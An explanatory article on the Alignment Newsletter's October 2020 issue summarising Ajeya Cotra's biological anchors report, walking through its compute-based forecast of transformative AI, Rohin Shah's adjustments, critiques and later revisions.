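# The Alignment Newsletter in October 2020 and its summary of Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report

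## What were the Alignment Newsletter and the draft report it summarised?

The Alignment Newsletter was a weekly digest of research on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in April 2018 and wrote most of it until the last issue, #173, in July 2022. Each issue summarised recent papers, blog posts and books for people working on alignment who could not read everything themselves.

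Issue #121, of 14 October 2020, covered only a long draft report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy. The report was about when to expect transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system by comparing it with quantities from biology, such as the computation a human brain performs. These quantities are the "biological anchors" of the issue's title.

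### Summaries with signed opinions

Shah described the newsletter's beginnings in *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019). The first issue, on 9 April 2018, went to two people, Shah and a test recipient. After a public announcement, the second issue went to 141 people. The list then grew slowly, with a few jumps. For example, 112 people joined in the week in July 2018 when Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, tweeted about favourite newsletters.

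An entry in the newsletter starts with a work's title, its authors and the name of whoever summarised it. The summary comes next, and many entries then add a separate paragraph of opinion under the summariser's name. Most of these paragraphs are labelled "Rohin's opinion", but other contributors wrote them too. One who signed as Flo, for instance, summarised a paper and gave an opinion on it in issue #122. Shah thought the opinions were probably the newsletter's key feature. People write up ideas they consider important, so even when they write honestly, they lean towards a favourable view of their own results. A researcher who wasn't involved in the work can help readers correct for that.

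In *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (2021), Shah described moving over the years from writing "advertisements" towards writing "explanations". An advertisement states a problem and a result so that readers can decide whether to open the paper, while an explanation teaches the main insight well enough that they don't need to. Shah regarded an issue devoted to a single work as the extreme case of an explanation, and gave the biological anchors issue as one example.

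Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks joined Shah as writers during the newsletter's first year, when an issue took 15 to 20 hours of work in all. Even with their help, Shah could not keep up a weekly schedule in the summer of 2019 and published fortnightly until a call for contributors brought in more people. That September, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the Berkeley research group to which Shah belonged, announced in *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) that the team had eight active summarisers, all with the option of pay, and that Georg Arndt had taken over as publisher. By the spring of 2021, more than half of the nine people who could in theory contribute had stopped writing summaries, and the rest wrote only occasionally. Shah was content with this because the newsletter had become more openly a record of one researcher's views.

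Robert Miles recorded the newsletter as a podcast, and Xiaohu Zhu offered in its first year to translate it into Mandarin. A public spreadsheet holds every summary the newsletter published. Shah half-seriously asked readers to think of the spreadsheet as the real product and the weekly email as its list of changes. Researchers could search the spreadsheet for an unfamiliar paper and read the summary and opinion before deciding whether to read the paper in full.

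### Who read it

The newsletter had 889 subscribers in April 2019 and 2,443 two years later. If the list grew evenly, a little over 2,000 people received the issue on Cotra's report. The typical open rate was just over 50% in 2019 and about 39% in 2021, or about 950 readers per issue in 2021. These figures exclude podcast listeners and people who read the newsletter on Twitter or on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites where many alignment researchers publish.

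Shah found it hard to say who the subscribers were. Researchers in AI safety, including those working on strategy and policy, could account for only 100 to 200 of the 889 in 2019, even if most of them had signed up. To learn about the others, Shah drew 25 names at random and looked them up:

| Group, in Shah's rough classification | People |
|---|---|
| Researchers with no publicly obvious interest in existential risk | 6 |
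| Could not easily be found | 5 |
| Members of the existential risk community | 4 |
| Students | 3 |
| People interested in AI and existential risk | 3 |
| AI researchers sympathetic to concern about existential risk | 2 |
| People involved with AI startups | 2 |

Existential risk means the risk of human extinction or of a comparable, permanent loss. A sample of 25 is too small to give reliable proportions, but it suggests that the newsletter reached well beyond the specialists Shah was writing for.

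Nearly all the specialists read it too, which Shah saw as a danger. If everyone in a small field picks up a belief from the same newsletter, each may take the others' agreement as further evidence for it. Shah was not very worried, because he thought the newsletter covered too much material for any one idea to spread widely. That reason is weaker for an issue like #121, which presented a single forecast to the whole readership.

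By 2021 Shah was selecting articles for the newsletter partly by how well they fitted a settled personal view of alignment, and told readers not to treat selection as a judgement of anyone's work. The autumn 2020 issues therefore record what one well-informed researcher thought others should know, and are a less dependable guide to everything the field was doing.

### Issues #118 to #122

The titles below are those in Shah's own list of issues on LessWrong, *Alignment Newsletter* (2018).

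| Issue | Title | Date |
|---|---|---|
| #118 | Risks, solutions, and prioritization in a world with many AI systems | 23 September 2020 (inferred) |
| #119 | AI safety when agents are shaped by environments, not rewards | 30 September 2020 (inferred) |
| #120 | Tracing the intellectual roots of AI and AI alignment | 7 October 2020 (inferred) |
| #121 | Forecasting transformative AI timelines using biological anchors | 14 October 2020 |
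| #122 | Arguing for AGI-driven existential risk from first principles | 21 October 2020 |

("AGI" in the last title stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do.)

The podcast's episode list, *Explore every episode of the podcast Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, dates #121 to 14 October 2020, #122 to 21 October and #123 to 28 October. These were all Wednesdays, which fits Shah's announcement in issue #69 that the newsletter would move from Mondays to Wednesdays. The dates of #118, #119 and #120 are inferences. Counting back a week at a time puts #120 on 7 October and the other two in late September. Shah sometimes missed a week, as in the second half of November 2020, and a similar gap would push the earlier issues further back. Probably only three of the five issues, #120 to #122, came out in October.

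Issue #121 also stands out for its length. The recording runs to almost 27 minutes, against about 15 for each of the next two.

In issue #122, a week after issue #121, Shah announced having just started as a research scientist at DeepMind, the AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Shah advised readers who had been taking summaries of CHAI's work "with a grain of salt", because Shah belonged to CHAI, to now do the same with summaries of DeepMind's. Shah promised to try not to favour the new employer, but added that nobody could know how well this would work. The warning has little bearing on issue #121, since Cotra's report came from neither organisation. Robert Wiblin, introducing a later interview, described Shah as head of AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind.

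### The draft report

*Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) appeared on LessWrong on 18 September 2020, less than four weeks before Shah's issue. The post is a short note, mostly qualifications, that links to a folder of documents. Cotra had worked mainly on the structure of the argument, so the particular estimates were "very much in flux" and many inputs were still loose. She had written most of the text before July, had not yet fully incorporated the comments received since then, and warned that there might well be errors. The conclusions did not yet represent Open Philanthropy's "institutional view", so Cotra asked people not to spread them in a "low-bandwidth way", for example by posting the main graphs on Facebook or Twitter.

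A graph of the probability of transformative AI by year looks finished, and people who see it on its own don't see the assumptions behind it. If it carried a funder's name, people might also think the organisation bases its grants on it.

The draft report came with a quantitative model written in Python. Ought, an organisation that was developing a forecasting platform called Elicit, had worked with Cotra to connect the model to Elicit so that readers could see how other people had filled in the model's inputs. Readers could also enter their own estimates, such as how much computation a transformative system would need while running, and obtain a personal forecast. This let them keep Cotra's framework but change her numbers, as Shah later did.

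One early reader, commenting under *Draft report on AI timelines*, called the draft the best thing anyone had written on the subject and compared its framework to climate scientists' models, rather than to simple extrapolation from past temperatures. The same reader thought Cotra's estimate of the computation required was substantially too high, and offered to hold back a list of criticisms until the official release. Cotra replied that there was no need to wait, since other projects had priority and a release could take a long time. Another commenter admired the effort but didn't change any beliefs because of it, doubting that brains and present-day neural networks are similar enough for the comparison to mean much.

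Shah first posted the summary in that same discussion, as a comment headed as the "planned summary" for the newsletter, which gave Cotra and other readers of the draft a chance to see it before subscribers did. It was nearly complete and included the forecast's median of 2052. On Cotra's inputs, there is a 50% chance that somebody will be able and willing to pay for the necessary training by that year. Shah replaced the graphs with a note explaining that they were still changing and were too easy to share on their own.

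The version in issue #121 has almost the same wording. It opens with a caveat that the numbers were those in the draft when Shah read it and might already be out of date. The issue shared the forecast widely, with some 2,000 people, but Cotra had objected to sharing conclusions without their reasoning, and Shah's summary is mostly reasoning.

### The basic terms

A toy example can introduce most of the few technical terms that Cotra's argument needs. Suppose a website estimates a flat's monthly rent in euros by multiplying its floor area in square metres by 15 and adding 200. For a flat of 40 square metres, it estimates 800 euros.

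The numbers 15 and 200 are the formula's **parameters**, the adjustable numbers that determine what a model produces from a given input. A neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, works the same way but has far more parameters. GPT-3, the best-known language model of 2020, had 175 billion.

A **FLOP** is one floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimals. Each guess at a rent takes one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOP. FLOP per second is the rate at which a computer performs these operations.

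**Inference compute** is the computation that a finished model uses while it runs. Cotra expresses it in FLOP per second. If visitors to the website ask for 50 guesses a second, the formula uses 100 FLOP per second.

**Training compute** is the total computation used to produce the model, measured in FLOP. A program can find the values 15 and 200 by starting with arbitrary values, using them to estimate the rent of a flat whose true rent it has, measuring the error and adjusting both values slightly to reduce it. If each such step takes 10 FLOP and the program takes 10,000 steps, the training compute is 100,000 FLOP. It is like the total petrol a learner driver burns before passing the test, as opposed to the litres per hour the driver uses afterwards.

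An **order of magnitude** is a factor of ten, so 100 kilometres is two orders of magnitude longer than one kilometre. The quantities in Cotra's report are so large and uncertain that it is easier to count their zeros than to write them out. For example, 10¹⁵ is a 1 followed by fifteen zeros, which Shah writes as 1e15. An estimate that is wrong by one order of magnitude is ten times too high or too low, which is a modest error in this kind of forecasting.

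**Transformative AI** is the only term here that can't be settled by calculation. It is defined by the size of its effect on the world. AI systems would qualify if they took over most of the work of laboratories, factories and offices, and changed daily life as much as steam power and the factory did. An app that sorts holiday photographs is useful but wouldn't qualify. A system could meet the definition without thinking as a person does, or even being good at everything a person is good at.

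## How does the model get from the human brain to the year 2052?

For each future year, Cotra's model compares the compute needed to train a transformative model with the most compute that any one actor could and would buy for a single training run. A transformative model is a single AI model whose copies, running together, would amount to transformative AI. The chance that somebody can train one by year Y is the chance that the compute required in year Y is at most the compute available.

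Shah states this correctly near the start of issue #121. Later in the issue, he writes that one can read off the probability that the compute required is "greater than" the compute available, which is the probability that nobody can train the model. This is only a wording error, and the forecast uses the correct version.

Each side of the comparison has two parts:

- Compute required = requirement with 2020 algorithms ÷ improvement in algorithms since 2020
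- Compute available = FLOP per dollar × dollars that someone will spend

Cotra gives the requirement as a probability distribution but the available compute as a single number for each year. All the spread in the forecast therefore comes from the requirement, and none from uncertainty about future chip prices or budgets. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that the distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and that Cotra spent most of her time on it and relatively little on the trends below.

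### Algorithms, hardware and money

Each of the three trends runs at a steady rate at first and then levels off at a ceiling.

Better algorithms reach the same result with less compute. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI had found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate, a halving every two to three years, because many groups had competed directly on the image test, while nobody can tune methods to reduce the compute needed for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. In her forecast, the total reduction levels off at between one and five orders of magnitude, with more room for improvement on harder tasks.

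For hardware, Cotra assumed that the FLOP a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years and level off after roughly a two-million-fold gain by 2100. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a later series of posts on the hardware side of such forecasts, lists the foreseeable gains behind this: a factor of 3 from more efficient transistors, a factor of 6 from chips designed for deep learning, and three separate factors of 2 from cheaper production and use. Together these make a 144-fold gain over about 20 years, or a doubling every 2.8 years, which is close to the assumed rate. Cotra, who hadn't interviewed any hardware experts, had little confidence in her hardware numbers. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, who compared several of the model's inputs with other people's forecasts, quote her as calling the hardware forecasts the "most likely to be knowably mistaken" in the document.

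The forecast for willingness to spend starts from AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. Its final training run took about 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million, which Cotra estimated was more than any other run in a published paper. She expected spending on the largest run to reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years. At that rate, it would reach the low hundreds of billions of dollars by 2040, which she thought possible because the big AI companies each held around $100 billion in cash and could borrow more.

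Cotra estimated the spending ceiling from the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which suggest that a government can spend about 0.75% of GDP a year on a project for four years. She raised this to 1% a year for five years, or 5% of one year's GDP in total, because transformative AI would be worth more. If the whole project costs five times as much as its final training run, the run can cost up to 1% of the GDP of the country with the largest economy, which Cotra assumed would grow at 3% a year. For the United States, the spending trend would reach this ceiling in the early 2040s.

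### From the brain to a running model

The model's main assumption is that a neural network that runs on about as much compute as a human brain would probably be transformative. The estimate of the brain's compute comes largely from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) by Joseph Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy.

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods. He gave the most weight to estimating how much arithmetic it would take to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce what the brain can do. This method suggests that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second is enough. The other three scale up from a part of the brain that machines can already imitate, such as the retina, or work from the brain's energy use or its internal communication. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more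 likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. These figures estimate what would be sufficient, which is easier to argue for than a minimum. Carlsmith also stressed that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

Cotra took 10¹⁵ FLOP per second as her median estimate for the brain. To get from this to a requirement for an AI model, she needed to know how 2020's neural networks compared with brains for the same amount of compute. The brain's figure never changes, so a forecaster who used it directly in 1980 would have arrived at the same requirement as one in 2020, despite 40 years of progress in algorithms.

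The evidence on this is loose. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, had compared human inventions with their natural counterparts and found them typically two to three orders of magnitude less energy-efficient. But AlphaStar uses about as much compute as a bee's brain, and Cotra thought it reasonable to call the two about equally sophisticated. A transformative model could also do without many skills that people evolved to survive in the wild, which she guessed would save about an order of magnitude. She set the median by judgement at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times the brain's figure, and widened the uncertainty considerably.

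### From a running model to a training run

Training compute depends on the model's size and on how much data it needs. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated the size from the number of FLOP per second for each parameter. A neural network typically performs 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass, which is one run from input to output. A model working at human speed might make 0.1 to 10 passes a second. People, for instance, speak about 2.5 words a second and react in about a quarter of a second. Each parameter would then account for 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per second. Cotra settled on about 30, which gives a model of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the human brain.

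The number of data points a model needs grows with its size according to a power law, K × P^α, where P is the number of parameters and K and α are constants. Theory suggests an α of about 1, so a model twice as large needs twice as much data. In experiments, OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* supports 0.37 or 0.74, depending on the measure, while *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* supports 1.39. Cotra gave more weight to the OpenAI result because it measured the data needed to reach a target accuracy, which was closer to her question. Her median for α was 0.8, so doubling the parameters raises the data requirement by about 74%. Shah gives 10¹³ data points for a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.

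Data points also differ in how much time they cover. A language model gets feedback on every word it predicts, but a model learning to run a company might get no feedback on a decision for months. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* compares running a company with balancing a pole on one's hand, and puts the difference in feedback time at up to eight orders of magnitude.

The effective horizon, H, is how long a model must act before it gets one meaningful piece of feedback. H is in subjective seconds, where one subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much as a person does in a second. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by acting and receiving rewards, H is the length of the task or 1/(1−γ), whichever is shorter. The discount factor γ sets how much each later step counts relative to the one before. With γ at 0.99, the horizon is at most 100 steps. Cotra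 assumed that one effective horizon of experience counts as one data point and that the same scaling law applies. A later paper, described in the post *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, gives this some support.

The rest is multiplication:

10¹⁶ FLOP per second × H seconds per data point × 10¹³ data points = H × 10²⁹ FLOP

Cotra's distributions are centred on about H × 10³⁰, ten times higher than Shah's total. Shah suspected that this was because Cotra had multiplied whole distributions, while he had multiplied only their medians in the summary. That can change the result, because the brain estimate has a long tail of high values and a model that uses more compute also has more parameters to train. The number of data points is probably another reason. In a worked estimate, Cotra uses 1,700 × P^0.8, which gives about 6 × 10¹⁴ data points for this model, some 60 times Shah's figure.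 That would raise the total to about H × 6 × 10³⁰, so her distributions are centred between this total and Shah's.

The brain estimate affects training compute through both the size of the model and the amount of data it needs. If a model needs ten times the compute to run, it has ten times the parameters and needs about six times the data, so training takes about 60 times the compute. Carlsmith's plausible range of four orders of magnitude for the brain therefore becomes about seven orders of magnitude for training compute.

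### How long is the horizon?

Cotra called the effective horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. She considered everything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible, and divided the range into three:

- **Short:** 1 to 1,000 seconds, with a median of 32 seconds
- **Medium:** 1,000 to a million seconds, or about 17 minutes to 12 days, with a median of 8.8 hours
- **Long:** a million to a billion seconds, or about 12 days to 32 years, with a median of about a year

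The argument for long horizons starts from how slowly neural networks learn. DeepMind trained AlphaStar on 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft, while professional players need a few years. Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, and she doubted researchers could write an algorithm that does so. They would probably have to train a model to be a good learner, which is called meta-learning. Evolution seems to have done this for animals by selecting better learners, with feedback only about once a generation, after months or years.

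To test this idea, she estimated the cost of training a model to master unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. Assuming a horizon of one hour and a model somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain, she arrived at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million. The high cost made it unsurprising that nobody had trained such a model.

Shorter horizons might also be enough. People can reward a model for steps that usually lead to good results, as parents praise a child for brushing its teeth long before the benefit appears. A model might also learn short pieces of reasoning and chain them together. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 beat strong players with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game takes about 20. It fought so well from moment to moment that its mediocre long-term strategy didn't matter.

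A task may also mix short and long feedback, and the average is very sensitive to the proportions. In one of Cotra's examples, a fixed share of the training data goes to the skills with the shortest horizon, the same share of the remainder goes to skills with a horizon ten times longer, and so on. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

### The six anchors

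The three horizon ranges give three anchors, all based on the brain's compute while running. Cotra added three more from other biological quantities.

The **genome anchor** assumes a model that uses as much compute to run as the brain but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10⁸, because evolution searched over compact genomes rather than whole brains. The horizon is 1 to 32 years. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design a network with so few parameters for its compute. She found the anchor more believable as a guide to how much long-horizon data an ordinary network would need. But a mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, so the anchor implies that a model that learns video games quickly should have cost only two or three million dollars to train, and nobody had built one. Shah left the genome anchor out of his own forecast.

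The **lifetime anchor** is the total computation a brain performs while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that is 10²⁴ FLOP, only ten times AlphaStar's training run. Cotra raised the median to about 10²⁷ FLOP, partly because neural networks already needed far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime and partly because babies inherit useful instincts. She still found the estimate hard to believe, because no company had trained a transformative model even though the estimate left a substantial chance that one could already have done so for a few million dollars.

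The **evolution anchor** is the total compute performed by all animal brains since the first neurons evolved. Cotra took the typical ancestor to be something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10,000 FLOP per second, and assumed a population of 10²¹ at any one time. Over about 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP. AlphaStar's training run used less compute than one second of evolution, yet its abilities go well beyond those of the first animals with neurons. Cotra took this as a reason to think researchers can do better than repeating evolution.

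Before combining the anchors, Cotra ruled out needing less compute than AlphaStar used and reduced the probability of needing less than 10²⁷ FLOP. This cut about 30% of the lifetime distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one, and raised the lifetime median to about 10²⁸ FLOP. She then weighted each anchor by the probability that it describes the cheapest workable way to train a transformative model.

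| Anchor | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Requirement halves every | Largest fall by 2100 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 100-fold | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 3 years | 100-fold | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 1,000-fold | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 1,000-fold | 30% |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10,000-fold | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 100,000-fold | 10% |
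| None of these | – | – | – | 10% |

(In Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a visual summary from 2022, the weights for short and long horizons are the wrong way round.)

Cotra treated the long-horizon anchor as a cautious default and thought there was about an 80% chance that this much compute or less would be enough. She gave medium horizons the most weight because she expected researchers to find some of the shortcuts described above, but not enough to bring the horizon down to minutes. The weights are her opinions, and she expected other people's to differ.

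### A worked example

The following illustration treats the short-horizon median of 10³¹ FLOP as certain and halves it every three years. It assumes that a dollar buys 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, roughly what AlphaStar's figures imply, and that hardware and spending follow the trends above. It ignores the ceilings.

| Year | FLOP per dollar | Spending on one run | Compute available | Compute required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
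| 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $1 billion | 4 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| 2030 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | $5.7 billion | 9 × 10²⁷ | 1 × 10³⁰ |
| 2035 | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | $32 billion | 2.0 × 10²⁹ | 3.1 × 10²⁹ |
| 2036 | 8.4 × 10¹⁸ | $45 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁹ | 2.5 × 10²⁹ |

In 2025, the computation required is almost 8,000 times what anyone would buy. The amount people would buy catches up with the requirement in about 2035 or 2036. Increased spending contributes the most to closing the gap, followed by better hardware and then better algorithms.

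Together the three trends gain a factor of about 2.35 a year, so using Cotra's H × 10³⁰ instead of Shah's H × 10²⁹ delays the crossing by less than three years. A long horizon raises the requirement by about seven orders of magnitude over a short one, which delays the crossing far more, especially since spending can grow only as fast as GDP once it reaches its ceiling.

### From 2052 to 2050

The full model repeats this comparison for every possible requirement and adds up the weighted results. The three anchors with the lowest requirements together have 35% of the weight, and the medium-horizon anchor brings the total to 65%. The median year, 2052, therefore depends mostly on the medium-horizon anchor.

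Epoch AI puts the probability that the compute will be affordable at about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The probability reaches 10% in 2031, and it can't go above 90% because Cotra assumed that nobody will develop transformative AI this century if none of the anchors is high enough.

To get transformative AI, developers who could afford the final training run would also need suitable data and training environments, and would have to make the system reliable. Regulation, a catastrophe or a loss of interest in AI could delay research. But developers might find a cheaper route, such as many specialised systems working together. The model is also based on a balanced, human-like set of abilities, whereas a system that is far better than people at some things and worse at others might be transformative sooner. Progress may also continue past the assumed ceilings, though more slowly.

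Cotra expected the obstacles to matter more in the early years, when researchers have had little time to find easier routes, and the shortcuts to matter more later. The model's early probabilities are therefore probably too high and its late ones too low. She guessed that the obstacles and shortcuts roughly cancel out around 2052, and she rounded her median forecast for transformative AI to 2050.

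She also tried other inputs to see how far the median could reasonably move. The earliest median she found plausible was 2040 and the latest was 2080. Even someone who accepts 2040 should therefore expect a 50% chance that transformative AI comes later. The lifetime and short-horizon anchors have a combined weight of 25% in the best-guess version and 50% in the version with the 2040 median.

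## Where did Shah's forecast differ, and how have both forecasts fared?

Shah entered his own estimates in Cotra's spreadsheet and adopted the resulting curve, slightly modified, as his forecast. Both the planned summary and the published issue gave his median as about 2055, five years later than Cotra's. He added that he rarely found a quantitative model convincing enough to use its output almost unedited.

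### Shah's four changes

Shah left out the genome anchor because he doubted that researchers would build networks with so few parameters for their compute. He also didn't expect the scaling laws measured on ordinary networks to apply to such networks if they were built. The genome anchor requires about a tenth as much compute as the medium-horizon anchor, so dropping it makes the forecast slightly later.

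He also moved weight towards shorter horizons, which makes the forecast earlier. He gave short horizons 30% instead of Cotra's 20%, medium horizons 40% instead of 30%, and long horizons 10% instead of 15%. That left 20%, down from Cotra's 25%, for the lifetime anchor, the evolution anchor and the chance that none of the anchors is high enough. Shah didn't say which of these he reduced.

Shah agreed with the reasons Cotra had listed for thinking the long-horizon anchor too conservative, and added another. If meta-learning takes a great deal of compute, developers can instead train a model directly on a transformative task such as scientific research. If a scientist takes a whole year to produce the equivalent of one data point, that is 2,000 hours at 40 hours a week, or about 7 × 10⁶ seconds. This is near the bottom of the long-horizon range, and Shah thought even this estimate much too high.

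In a later comment under Cotra's draft, he described another way to reduce training compute. A model could learn most of what it needs from short-horizon data, such as text, which takes less compute to train on, and then need much less long-horizon data. Using OpenAI's measurements of how well learning carries over between tasks, he estimated that this would cut the compute for a very long-horizon task by a little more than a factor of ten. He had already expected a reduction of roughly that size, so he did not change his forecast.

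Shah's third change was to lower Cotra's estimate of companies' willingness to spend, which makes the forecast later. He thought her figures were closer to the most companies might spend than to what they would spend. If a whole project costs ten times as much as its final training run, a $1 billion run in 2025 implies a $10 billion project. That was about 40% of Google's annual research budget at the time, or 10% of the budget over four years. Shah didn't rule it out, but he found it remarkably high for a project only five years away.

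Finally, he allowed more time for obstacles. Developers would have to make a transformative model aligned, robust and reliable before they could profit from it, and a public backlash might delay its use. If this had been his only disagreement, he would have moved the 2052 forecast from Cotra's model to 2055 or 2060, whereas she rounded it to 2050.

### Must a model be aligned to make money?

In the comments under issue #121, a reader questioned the point about alignment because they thought a badly aligned model could still be profitable if its training rewarded something close to profit and its mistakes couldn't cost much. A trading firm, for example, can limit how much of its fund an AI system controls.

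Shah replied that even simple statistical models make money, and that asking whether they are aligned isn't meaningful. His claim was about transformative systems, whose mistakes could almost certainly do far more harm. He didn't see how a trading system could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. It would have to become a near-omniscient superintelligence while its developers badly misjudged it, and he thought both unlikely. The reader answered that the developers' beliefs made no difference, because research that ignored safety might look profitable at every stage until a catastrophe.

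The delay Shah predicts depends on developers having to solve alignment before they can profit. If the reader is right, unsolved alignment problems make transformative AI more dangerous but don't delay it.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Scott Alexander drew on Shah's summary for *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Much of the review concerns *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI risk, attacks Cotra's method.

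Yudkowsky argued that brains and machines use computation so differently that knowing how much a brain uses is little help in predicting when people will build AI. The first successful design might not even have the quantities Cotra estimated, such as a number of parameters. Earlier forecasters had also based predictions on comparisons between brains and machines. For example, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040, according to the forecasting group AI Futures (2025). Yudkowsky also suspected that a model like GPT-3, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. He noted that Cotra's median was 30 years away, consistent with Platt's law, a half-joking rule that every AI forecast predicts AI in 30 years.

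Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy, replied that the draft report was most useful for bounding the date, and that Yudkowsky had read it as an attempt to pinpoint the date. He argued that once developers can afford a brute-force method, they will probably use it unless they have already found something cheaper. An unforeseen method would therefore bring the date forward, which is consistent with the bound. His argument requires only that something fairly close to current methods would work with enough compute and a few more decades of research, which Karnofsky thought likely and Yudkowsky thought unlikely.

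Karnofsky also denied that past forecasts follow Platt's law closely. He wrote that Moravec's original prediction would look impressive if transformative AI arrived between 2025 and 2040, as Yudkowsky seemed to expect.

Deep learning has kept improving well past the point where Yudkowsky expected it to stop, which supports Karnofsky's premise. But Yudkowsky expected AI much sooner than Cotra did, and many forecasters have since moved towards his dates. Calling Cotra's forecast a bound doesn't fully excuse its 2050 date either, because she had described her probabilities as a rough central estimate rather than a particularly cautious one.

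### Cotra's revisions

In 2022, two years after writing most of the draft, Cotra moved her median forward by a decade.

| Chance of transformative AI | 2020 forecast | 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2040 |
| 60% | about 2064 | 2050 |

Her most important reason was that she now had a less demanding threshold in mind. In 2020 she had pictured a system that could do almost any job a person can do remotely, especially in science. She now thought it would be enough to automate most AI research, because the resulting systems could quickly develop others that automate everything else. If these systems made research ten times faster, they could do ten years of work in one year.

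Programming is also easier to learn from short-horizon training than most sciences, partly because so much code is available to train on. Cotra's main argument for longer horizons was that models would need to learn new skills as efficiently as a person. That argument mattered less now that she expected models to speed up AI research before they had this ability. She therefore added an anchor for language models scaled up to roughly the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one second.

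Several smaller changes also moved her forecast earlier. Profits from early systems would pay for more research, progress in deep learning hadn't stalled, and scores on some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters predicted. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. At the growth rate in the previous section's worked example, that correction alone makes the crossing almost three years earlier.

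Cotra has since moved her forecast earlier again. In a comment, she gave roughly a 25% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032, though for a considerably weaker milestone than transformative AI. Her 2020 model gives about a 5% chance that training a transformative model will be affordable by 2028, and 9 to 11% by 2031 or 2032.

### The Chinchilla result

In 2022 DeepMind found a more efficient way to divide compute between a model's size and its data. OpenAI's earlier scaling law implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make its model 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as much data. DeepMind found that both should grow by a factor of about 3.2. It tested this with Chinchilla, a language model with a quarter of the parameters of its earlier model Gopher and four times the data. Chinchilla took the same compute to train as Gopher and performed better on a wide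 range of tests.

In the newsletter's last issue, Shah pointed out that this result affects forecasts in opposite directions. People who extrapolate from recent progress should expect transformative AI sooner, because developers can now get more from the same compute. But Cotra's forecast sets the number of parameters by comparison with the brain, and a neural network of that size now appears to need more data, so changing only that input makes the forecast later. Shah wasn't sure whether to reduce the assumed size as well, since the reasoning behind it had hardly changed.

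The data needed to train a model now seemed to grow in proportion to its size, instead of to its size to the power of 0.8. A model 100,000 times larger than another would then need 100,000 times the data instead of 10,000 times, so training it would take ten times the compute Cotra had assumed. A commenter in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* put the effect on the forecast from Cotra's model at a few years, while another thought the real date should move earlier. Cotra counted the result as a reason for a later date. The result delays the forecast, even though it offers a way to train good models with less compute, because the forecast depends heavily on the assumption that a transformative model must be about as large as a brain.

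### Which inputs were wrong?

Alexander returned to the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026. He thought Cotra had been right that more compute would drive progress and that progress would be fairly smooth. He blamed the forecast's late date mainly on its input for the rate of algorithmic progress.

His figures come from John Crox's *Takeoff Speeds Update* (2025), which used Epoch AI's measurements to update a successor to Cotra's model. The table compares those measurements with Cotra's assumptions. Each number is a yearly multiple, so 2 means doubling every year.

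| Input | Cotra's assumption | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 2.6 to 4 until 2025, then 1.4 | about 2.5 |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3 | 1.35 to 1.6 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 to 1.4 | about 3 |
| Combined | 4 to 7 until 2025, then about 2.5 | about 12 |

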